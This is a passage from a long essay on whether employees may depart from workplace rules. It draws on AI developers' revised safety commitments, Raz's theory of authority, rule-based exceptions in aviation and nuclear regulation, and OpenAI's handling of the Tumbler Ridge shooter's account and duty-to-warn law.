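Employees who gave assurances of their own have a duty that the company can't cancel. Habryka says that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against future temptation. Thomas says that he and other employees acted poorly, in hindsight, by presenting the commitments as firmer than they were. An employee who persuaded a friend to take a job that way owes the friend a correction, whatever the company has decided since. Robert Long, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a senior employee who had called the policy a commitment should have fought the change or admitted that "we decided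 to break our commitment". That seems about right, but it doesn't mean that the employee must keep following a rule that everyone else has dropped.

### Pacific Bell's promise

American courts have faced a similar problem with promises of job security. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. The company warned them in 1990 that the policy might not last, announced in October 1991 that it would end the policy, and did so in April 1992. Former managers sued.

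In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the company. The majority held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without interfering with benefits employees have already earned. It held that the managers had accepted the new terms by continuing to work. The majority also answered a version of Habryka's objection. It accepted that a promise one side can drop at will is illusory, but found that Pacific Bell's promise was not, because the company had to honour it while it was in force and could end it only within those limits.

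The dissenting judges thought that the policy already set the condition for ending it. Pacific Bell had told its managers that this condition was not an "easy out" and referred to a serious financial situation, and it did not claim in court to be in one. Chief Justice George objected that the majority had made the promise binding only as long as the employer wanted to keep it. He would have let the company change the terms for new employees, but required it to offer existing employees something in return and get their individual consent.

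*Asmus* has limits. ELInfoNet's *California Court Rules Employer Had No Right to Eliminate Reduced Sales Quotas* reports that in 2010 a state appeals court sent a dispute between an insurer and its agents to trial because it was unclear whether the policy at issue had an indefinite duration.

An employee would struggle to sue over a commitment to pause training, even under the dissent's rule, because the commitment is not an employment benefit. *Asmus* matters more for Anthropic's promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches. The company could probably withdraw that promise for the future if it gave fair notice. It would have a much weaker case for withdrawing it from someone who had already reported a breach, since she took the risk while the promise was in force.

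The majority's limits are also a reasonable moral minimum for changing a safety rule. Anthropic kept the first policy and its successors in place for a reasonable time, more than two years, before replacing them. It is more doubtful that the company gave reasonable notice, because version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced. The idea that people accept a change by staying at work is less convincing as a moral claim than as a legal one. A researcher may stay because she thinks she can do good there, which doesn't show that she accepts the change.

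### Good and bad reasons to revise

A safety rule would be worse if nobody could revise it. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chat programs, and the policy set requirements for systems that nobody had built. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment based on a bad forecast can take up safety staff's time and tempt them to satisfy only the letter of the rule. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard.

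One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether the company would still have made the change if keeping the rule had been no burden. The May 2025 amendment does badly on this test, since no company would turn down protection against theft by its own staff if that protection were no burden. But the test is too strict to use alone, because some precautions take a lot of work and achieve little, and dropping one can free people for more useful work. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. The change was convenient for Anthropic, which had just missed a deadline, but it may also have produced better tests.

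A more useful test is what the company has learned since it wrote the rule. By this standard, the case for version 3.0 is mixed. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were hard to apply and that the threat of a pause put pressure on its risk assessments. Both are good reasons to redesign the thresholds. It had less to learn about reckless competitors, which it had already considered in the 2023 footnote. Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. So the new evidence is a better reason to change how the company decides when a model is dangerous than to let its response depend on its rivals.

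Timing and openness matter too. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the highest danger levels, which is more credible than waiting until a particular model needed the exception. It also added public risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of goals the company has completed or changed, so outsiders can check whether it met a goal or merely dropped it. In October 2026, Anthropic retired a goal on automated attempts to defeat its safeguards, saying it had met the goal.

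In late November 2026, Anthropic held back new models though no commitment required it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* (Tahiti Infos) describes a six-week delay, planned until January, that the company will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress. Mowshowitz had said in the spring that he would admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but six weeks is probably too short to count. An engineer who thinks in January that the safeguards still aren't ready can argue for a longer delay, but she can no longer cite the old commitment to pause.

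## When may an employee depart from a rule that seems wrong in the case at hand?

A company can't revise its rules every time they fit a case badly, so an employee will sometimes face a rule that is still in force but looks like a mistake. The engineer in the hospital case seemed right to break the launch procedure. But most people who break a rule think their case is special, and many of them are wrong, so she needs some way to tell whether she is wrong too.

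### Why let the company decide?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why someone might follow an instruction she disagrees with. His account, set out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), has three steps.

He starts from the claim that an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The engineer already has reasons not to endanger anyone and not to hold up useful work, and a good launch procedure reflects both.

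He called his test of legitimate authority the normal justification thesis. One person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with her own reasons by treating the first person's instructions as binding than by working out for herself what those reasons require. An AI developer could meet this condition on biological weapons. It may have consulted biologists, it has seen how earlier launches went, and it wrote the procedure when nobody faced a launch deadline. The engineer, by contrast, has three days and an impatient manager. But the answer can vary with the person and the subject. A staff biologist who designed the unfinished test may have less reason than her colleagues to defer to the company about it.

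The last step explains why a rule is more than advice. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator can't sensibly treat the ruling as one more consideration and then decide the matter again, because the arbitrator has already taken their arguments into account. Raz thought that authority works in the same way. The company has already weighed delay against danger, and if the engineer weighs them again, she relies on her own judgment and loses the benefit of the company's. So the rule gives her what Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Moreso (2024) explains in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* that Raz thought a legal norm gives people both a reason to do what it prescribes and an exclusionary reason not to act on the reasons against doing it. The exclusion applies only to what the engineer does, so she may still think the launch procedure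 too strict, say so at every meeting and campaign to change it.

Raz thought that an instruction excludes only some of the reasons against following it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Jeremy, a soldier whose commander orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good arguments for disobeying. Jeremy thinks his friend may be right but that it isn't for him to judge, though he would still refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

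Which reasons a company rule excludes presumably depends on what the company was in a position to settle. The people who wrote the launch procedure knew that partial results would sometimes look harmless and that managers would sometimes be in a hurry, so the engineer can't use either as a reason to sign. The writers probably never thought of anything like the attacks on the hospitals, so she has to weigh that danger herself. An order to delete unfavourable results would fail at the second step, because hiding evidence of danger doesn't help anyone avoid endangering people.

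Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which isn't a whole number. If the total is a whole number, it is clearly wrong, though it may be wrong by very little. Another total might be off by thousands and look fine until someone redoes the sum. Raz took no position on whether a clearly mistaken instruction still binds. But an exception for clear mistakes would weaken authority little, because people can spot them without repeating the authority's reasoning. A procedure that requires a test on a server the company scrapped last year is clearly mistaken. A procedure based on a greatly exaggerated estimate of the danger from biology may be a greater mistake, but the engineer could find that out only by redoing the company's risk assessment, which she was supposed to leave to the company.

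Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. If the engineer would make better decisions by following a rival company's launch procedure, she has an excellent reason to copy it, but that doesn't entitle the rival to discipline her when she departs from it. Darwall seems right. Something else, such as her promise or her acceptance of the job, must explain why her own employer may hold her to its procedure. Raz's account is better at explaining how much she should trust her own opinion once she has a duty to follow the procedure.

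She also has to know that the company deserves her trust. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. An employee who sees only a redacted risk assessment will find this requirement hard to meet. But she can look at the company's record, for example whether the tests it insisted on ever found anything, and whether it has dropped tests that never did.

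### Managers who know less than their staff

Raz's test for legitimate authority is hard for the engineer's manager to meet, because the manager probably knows less about the unfinished test than she does. Christopher McMahon addresses this problem in *Authority and Democracy* (1994), which extends Raz's theory to companies. He distinguishes the authority of experts from authority based on a promise and authority based on the need to cooperate. He thinks a promise may be enough in a small organisation, but he explains managers' authority in large ones mainly by the need to cooperate.

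Suppose the ten members of a launch team each have a different opinion about how much testing is enough. If they all act on their own opinions, nobody can rely on anyone else's approval. Nearly all of them would do better, by their own standards, under one shared procedure, even if none of them would have chosen it. So the engineer has a reason to follow a procedure she thinks is slightly wrong, unless it is so bad that she would prefer everyone to act on their own opinions. The same reason supports following the written procedure over her manager's request to sign early, because her colleagues are relying on the procedure and most of them don't know about the request.

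McMahon concluded that if managers' authority rests on cooperation, there is a presumption that employees should share in exercising it democratically. Few companies would welcome this, and AI developers do not generally let engineers vote on launch procedures. Hsieh (2007), in *Managers, Workers, and Authority*, examines Thomas Christiano's reply that McMahon hasn't ruled out a promise as the basis of managers' authority. If a promise is the basis, the presumption disappears. *Authority and Democracy in Corporate Governance?* (2007) objects more broadly that McMahon's idea of a reason for action leaves out the kind of rationality that does much to explain and justify authority in business. The dispute matters more for how companies should make their rules than for what the engineer should do on launch day.

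### Rule-worship

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained why even a good rule gives bad results in some cases. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers, but the ban also keeps out a sleepy old dog that would annoy nobody, and it does nothing about a shouting drunk. In a review of Schauer's book *Playing By the Rules*, published under the same title, DeCew calls his view of rules as "crude probabilistic generalizations" a central theme. The launch rule likewise delays models that have nothing wrong with them, and it would let through a model with a danger that no test covers.

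If the engineer followed the rule only when she thought it served its purpose, she would be deciding from scratch whether the release was safe, and the rule would make no difference to what she did. To follow a rule, she has to give it some weight even in cases where it serves no purpose. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) argues that this drawback is often worth accepting, partly because rules allocate power among decision-makers. The launch rule takes a decision away from tired people near a deadline and gives it to whoever wrote the list of tests, which can be sensible even when the tired people happen to be right.

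The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that this attitude could turn into superstition. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he attacked "restricted" utilitarians, who judge an act by whether it falls under a good rule and use consequences only to judge the rule. He asked why someone who cares about consequences should keep a rule when they know that breaking it will prevent misery, and he called doing so rule-worship. In his later essay in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he suspected some non-utilitarians of the same thing. The charge is strong in the hospital case.

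But Smart's question is about someone who *knows* that breaking the rule will do more good, and the engineer usually only believes it. Smart allowed that a utilitarian should often follow rules of thumb, because she has no time to calculate or is likely to calculate in her own favour. Both are true of an engineer three days before a launch. So in the ordinary case Smart could give her the same advice as Raz, though he would deny that the procedure excludes any of her reasons.

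A different reply is that the engineer may be right to break the rule even if the rule is a good one. If a company lets engineers skip a test whenever they feel sure, overconfident engineers will skip it too, not just careful ones. So the company may do best to forbid every skip, even though some would be harmless. Alexander (1991) argues in *The Gap* that a gap is always possible between what people have reason to do, even after counting the value of rules, and what they have reason to make their rules and officials require. This is not a contradiction, because the engineer is choosing one act while the company is choosing a policy for hundreds of people. She could therefore do the right thing, and the company could still be right to hold a disciplinary hearing.

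*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* describes how rule-makers have reasons to hope that people will believe, falsely, that following a rule is right in every case it covers. The phrase "never, under any circumstances", familiar from safety training, encourages this belief. Encouraging it is unpleasant, and seems a poor method for an AI developer, whose engineers will eventually find the exceptions and may then distrust the sound rules as well. A company does better to admit that exceptions exist and to restrict who can use them.

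### One day against a hundred

How sure would the engineer have to be? Suppose that skipping a test saves one day, but costs a hundred days of withdrawal and repair if the test was needed. Let $p$ be the chance that it was needed. On average, skipping gains her

$$1 - 100p \text{ days,}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 1 per cent. Skipping pays only if she is right more than 99 per cent of the time when she thinks a test unnecessary.

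Suppose an experienced engineer is right 95 times in 100 when she judges that a required test can be skipped. If each test takes a day and each wrong skip loses a hundred days, then skipping a hundred tests saves a hundred days and loses five hundred. The company would be much better off if she ran every test. Raz's normal justification thesis describes this situation.

Now suppose that she wants to stop a release although every required test is complete. Stopping costs a day, and saves a hundred if the model has a fault that her check would find. On average it gains

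$$100p - 1 \text{ days,}$$

where $p$ is now the chance of such a fault. Stopping pays whenever that chance is above 1 per cent. An engineer whose alarms are false 95 times in 100 sounds like a nuisance, but if she stops a hundred releases, she costs the company a hundred days and saves it five hundred.

Although the threshold is 1 per cent in both cases, she must be almost certain before she departs from the rule towards less caution, while a modest suspicion is enough to depart from it towards more. So the company's rules can have much authority over an engineer who wants to skip a test and very little over one who wants an extra day to look at something odd. This is a good reason for a company to make refusal easy, as Anthropic does by protecting staff who refuse to take part in a violation, and to make waivers hard to get.

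The figures are invented, and changing them can move the threshold a long way. Let $c$ be the cost of delay, $L$ the loss from a fault that gets through, $d$ the share of faults that the test catches, and $p$ the chance that the model has a fault. Skipping the test then pays if

$$p < \frac{c}{dL}.$$

If a test catches only half of the faults, skipping it is better when the chance of a fault is below 2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. In the hospital case, delay is dangerous. If a day of attacks is as bad as fifty ordinary days of delay, skipping even a perfect test is better when the chance of a fault is below 50 per cent. An AI developer that believes its delays help more reckless competitors could try the same argument, which is one reason to be careful about who sets $c$.

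The example also assumes that the engineer knows $p$. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance by thinking hard about a model, and the answer depends on which it is. Her estimate is likely to be worst for rare disasters, because she has never seen one. Days are also a poor measure of the harm an epidemic does.

The calculation also leaves out other people. Near the threshold, 99 alarms in 100 are false, and colleagues will stop listening long before the hundredth. If any of twenty people can stop a release, it can't go ahead until the most nervous of them agrees. The example also omits her promise and her colleagues' reliance on her signature, and it gives her only two choices. In practice, she can usually phone someone with the authority to waive the test, which takes an hour. Finally, a reason to stop a release doesn't justify every way of stopping it. The calculation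 gives the same result whether she withholds her own approval or secretly breaks the release system, but only withholding approval leaves the decision with people who can be held accountable for it.

### Pilots, reactor operators and ships

Other dangerous trades have had longer to think about this, and some of them write the exception into the rule.

Pilots have the most freedom to depart from a rule. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, without prior approval. The pilot must send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

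Nuclear operators get a narrower exception, in 10 CFR 50.54(x). As eCFR gives it, a plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency if three things are true: the action is reasonable, it is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people adequately or equally well is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. (At a plant that has closed for good, a certified fuel handler may do so.)

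The plant must then report this departure from its technical specifications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, unless it has already reported the event as a declared emergency, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the exception allowing such departures in a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, so American regulators evidently still think it worth having.

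The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may decide to depart from a rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. They don't need an operator's licence or the operator's agreement. This is a little surprising, since it lets a manager overrule the person who knows the controls best. But the manager must meet the same conditions as the operator, and a production target does not satisfy any of them.

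At sea, the exception is vaguer. Rule 2 of the international collision regulations (as printed in the Irish Statute Book) requires sailors to have due regard to special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules necessary "to avoid immediate danger". It names no one who must approve the departure and requires no report. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) discusses a related exception in Rule 17, for the ship that should normally hold its course while the other gives way. That ship may depart from its obligations only if this is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision.

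Rule 2 also holds a master or crew member responsible for neglecting a precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances required, even if they followed all the other rules. By that standard, an engineer who notices a serious danger that no test covers can't defend her approval by pointing to a completed checklist.

These exceptions all allow departures to meet a danger, not to save time. The nuclear rules have a second exception, for national security emergencies rather than the plant's own safety. But only a law or a presidential order can establish such an emergency, and the objectives have to come from the national command authority through the Commission, so the operator on shift can't invoke the exception by deciding that the country needs the electricity. An AI developer's staff might likewise come to believe that beating a rival matters more than a test, but the nuclear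 model suggests that the decision shouldn't be theirs.

Suppose a company copied the nuclear exception into its launch procedure. In the ordinary case, the engineer's manager could not use it, because a launch date is not an emergency. In the hospital case, the conditions about danger would be met, but the engineer would still need approval from someone with a named rank, and nobody can be reached. A pilot's exception would let her act alone. Pilots need that freedom because they have only seconds to act, and being on the plane themselves gives them a strong incentive not to abuse it. An engineer can generally telephone someone, so the nuclear model suits her better, as long as the company keeps a person on call at all hours. Anthropic's reporting policy allows exceptions by form, which may work well for exceptions that staff can foresee, but less well for an urgent one in the middle of the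 night.

### What happens when people bend the rules quietly

Rules with written exceptions are worth little if staff break them every day without using the exceptions. *Bending The Rules*, a 1998 study of the offshore industry by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, lists the main reasons workers break rules. Workers expect to have to bend the rules to get the work done, feel experienced enough to manage without them, see opportunities for short cuts, and have to improvise when planning is poor.

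The second of these gives reason to doubt that experts will know when to make an exception. Some of the people who feel most confident that a rule wasn't meant for them may know better. But that confidence comes with experience and success, so an engineer who is right 95 times in 100 is likely to feel it.

The Human Diver's *Violations are common...So don't be surprised when people break rules* (2015), an article on a diving safety site, quotes the study's headline finding that 78 per cent of the offshore workers surveyed either reported breaking rules or would have no problem with doing so, while 22.5 per cent offered a reasonable guarantee that they hadn't and wouldn't. The 78 per cent includes people who only might break a rule, and it relies on what workers were willing to admit. It doesn't show how often they broke rules or how serious the breaches were. The same article quotes an online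 survey drawing on 50 offshore companies, in which half of the respondents found it difficult to refuse clients or senior staff who demanded something that might compromise safety. Written permission to refuse may not be enough for people in that position.

Quiet rule-breaking can do the most damage where other people assume that everyone is following the rules. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, a former army officer, studied this single accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000), using the official investigations and other records. He found that separate units had gradually drifted away from the written procedures, each for sensible local reasons, and he called this practical drift. The fighter pilots understood that nobody was to enter the area before they had swept it, but the helicopters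 had been doing so for some time. An AI developer's executives could also wrongly assume that a rule was being followed if engineers had a private habit of signing off when the tests were only nearly done.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on NASA's documents, transcripts of official interviews and her own interviews, and concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and each time NASA's formal reviews had accepted the damage as a tolerable risk, until it seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

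On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They had some worrying evidence but not the firm data that NASA's reviewers expected, and managers overruled them. If a 1 per cent chance of a fault is enough to justify stopping a launch, reviewers are wrong to require engineers to prove the danger before they will stop it. A company could make this mistake while following all its safety rules.

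Vaughan and Snook each chose a disaster and worked backwards, so their books don't show how many organisations drift for years without harm. Some rule-breaking may keep work going safely under rules that nobody could follow in full. In *Rationalizing Violation*, Busby and Iszatt-White describe the research as sharply divided over whether breaking safety rules is a dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by. Both could be true of different rules. In either case, a company learns something from a departure that the employee reports. If she skips a useless test and says so, the company can drop it. If she skips it and signs as usual, the test stays on the list and the next engineer learns that signatures are unreliable.

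Evidence from technology companies is thinner. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* draws on 55 interviews at two high-tech companies. Employees broke or bent secrecy rules when the rules obstructed their work, cut them off from people they exchanged knowledge with, or threatened their sense of who they were. Interviews at two companies can't show how common this is, but they show that some of the employees were caught between conflicting obligations. A bad exception to a secrecy rule is also harder to undo than one to a launch rule, because a company can withdraw a model but can't make anyone forget what an employee told them.

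## What if the rule says not to warn people outside the company?

An engineer who distrusts a launch can withhold her approval and leave the decision to others in the company. But if a chatbot user seems to be planning a murder, the police are best placed to stop it. If the company decides not to call them, an employee who disagrees has to accept the decision, keep arguing or call the police herself. Some OpenAI employees faced that choice in June 2025.

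### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

OpenAI confirmed that much in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for a violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her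 name became public.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, summarises the same newspaper report differently, writing that the dozen employees themselves decided not to call. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that OpenAI banned the account because she had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall.

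Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and that thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, or someone who worked under him, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved. Lehane is not a defendant, and one of these complaints makes the claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

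OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and said the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. He also denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address whether any investigator recommended a referral.

British Columbia and the local school district have also sued, and by November there were 41 cases. No court has ruled on the allegations. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the hidden passages in the complaints be made public on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The parties still have to settle which parts of the full chat records to redact.

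### What the threshold asked

According to The Decoder, the threshold is a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A user's messages could fall short of it because the threat doesn't seem credible, or because it seems credible but not imminent. The second possibility matters more for a planned attack, because someone planning one may give no date.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now consider that a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new protocol. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting.

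The published wording barely changed. In April, OpenAI still said that it notified the police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under nearly the same wording, OpenAI did not refer the account in June 2025 but would have referred it in February 2026. An employee who thought in June that the account met the threshold was not obviously misreading it.

Courts have also had trouble defining imminence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose that a man planned to murder prostitutes in one area of Vancouver. The court required the danger to be clear, serious and imminent, but held that a danger could be imminent without a set time limit if the threat created a sense of urgency. By that standard, several days of messages about shooting people might count as an imminent danger even if they gave no date.

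A rule that requires staff to call the police when a risk is credible and imminent does not forbid calling them in other cases. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the privacy policy in force for Canadian users in June 2025 let the company share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to. OpenAI could therefore have reported Van Rootselaar without breaking its published rules. For an employee, the obstacles were presumably her duty to keep users' conversations confidential and a decision against reporting by people who had the authority to make it.

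### Therapists, bystanders and chatbots

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers they did nothing to create. An adult who watches a toddler drown in a paddling pool has usually committed no legal wrong, even if the rescue would have been easy.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and released him because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior then directed that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents when Poddar killed her about two months later.

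The California Supreme Court held that if a therapist concludes, or by the standards of his profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", while recognising that patients need confidentiality.

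This duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police also knew about the danger Poddar posed, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar.

California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The state's supreme court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A California statute now limits a therapist's liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

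OpenAI relies on these limits. Its lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 18 November, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also pointed out that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. In a case about another shooting, at Florida State University, OpenAI has denied a duty to warn, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026).

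The point about the school would not help OpenAI in every case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed his account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day although the names of people he was targeting, including hers, appeared in the chat logs. If that is true, the company could easily have identified a potential victim. She would still need to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to protect her.

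The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who does so may have a duty to protect people, even without a special relationship. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent ideas. This argument seems more promising than comparing a chatbot to a psychotherapist, though the plaintiffs would have to prove that the conversations made her more dangerous.

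OpenAI has asked for the cases to be heard in British Columbia. The common law there doesn't impose a general duty to rescue either, and in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold party hosts liable for a crash that a drunken guest caused on his way home. Even if a court finds that the company had a duty to warn, the reviewer who read the messages probably had no duty of her own to warn anyone, since she dealt with the user only through her job.

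### Privacy law lets the company call

Privacy law would not have stopped OpenAI from calling the police in an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids certain online services from disclosing their users' messages. But a provider may disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security, though the business must then inform the person whose information it disclosed in writing. British Columbia's privacy statute has one too. None of these exceptions requires a company to disclose anything.

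The American act may not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the court documents sealed, but Judge Corley said the company had not shown that the act applied. If it does apply, its emergency exception covers American government bodies, so OpenAI might have had to reach the RCMP through the FBI. That inconvenience would not have been much of a reason to do nothing.

These exceptions give OpenAI's threshold some support. A company that reports a user who is odd and angry, but not about to hurt anyone, may fall outside every emergency exception. But the American exception depends on what the provider believes in good faith, so a company that makes an honest mistake in an alarming case faces little legal risk.

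An employee can't easily rely on these exceptions. The American one covers the "provider" and the Canadian federal one covers the "organization", and an employee who calls the police after her company has refused to do so probably isn't exercising the company's discretion. She would also probably be breaking her employment contract. Whether whistleblower law would protect her is a separate question.

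David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the authorities. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also thinks the law should require companies to report violent threats. Under such a law, an employee who had argued for a warning and been overruled could say the company was breaking the law, not just that it had used its discretion badly.

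### The case for calling anyway

Suppose a reviewer has read the messages, believes the threat is credible and has failed to persuade her managers. Her strongest reason to call the police is that lives may depend on it. The chance of an attack doesn't have to be high to justify a phone call, just as a small chance of a serious fault can justify delaying a launch.

She also doesn't have to be sure, because a report does not settle what happens to the user. The police can find out things the company can't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether the family has asked for help before, and they can close the file if they find nothing. If the company keeps the messages to itself, nobody who could make those enquiries knows there is a reason to.

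Her promise of confidentiality is a weaker objection than it looks, because it doesn't cover silence about a preventable murder, just as the engineer's promise didn't cover deleting unfavourable test results. If she tells only the police, and only what they need to find the user and assess the threat, she harms privacy much less than if she gave the chat logs to a newspaper.

Banning the user may add to the reasons for calling. A ban stops her from using that account, but it doesn't take away any guns she has, and the company may no longer be able to monitor her. Van Rootselaar went on using ChatGPT through an account that OpenAI says it did not know about. A ban without a referral is therefore a poor compromise if the reviewer is right about the danger.

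### The case for deferring

Delaying a launch by a day costs the company some money, but reporting a user can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a distressed teenager or a novelist who writes about massacres. A visit from armed officers could frighten the user or end in violence. If people learn that a chatbot company passes on their darkest thoughts, some will stop sharing them, including people the chatbot might have steered towards help.

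The number of innocent people could be large. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. Suppose that its systems flag a million accounts for violent content, and that 100 belong to people who are planning an attack. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 90 of those 100, and wrongly judge 1 per cent of the other users to be credible threats. That adds 9,999 false alarms, and the chance that a user whom they judge to be a credible threat is really planning an attack is

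$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The police would receive about 112 reports for every real planner. That might be acceptable if each report led to a quiet conversation, but not if each led to a raid. These figures are invented. Van Rootselaar's case had probably survived more scrutiny than most, since about a dozen people reportedly discussed it, so the true chance that a case like hers involves a real planner could be much higher. But a reviewer who sees one frightening conversation can easily forget how many others resemble it, and a company that has followed up thousands may be in a better position to judge.

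Letting any one person call the police also leaves the decision to the most nervous, as it does with stopping a release. Imagine that twelve reviewers read the messages of a harmless user, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that she is dangerous. If any of them may call the police alone, the chance that at least one will is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

Reviewers who discuss a case can correct some of each other's mistakes, so the real figure should be lower. But a reviewer who still calls after the discussion is one the others couldn't reassure, and she should ask herself why eleven people with the same evidence reached a different conclusion.

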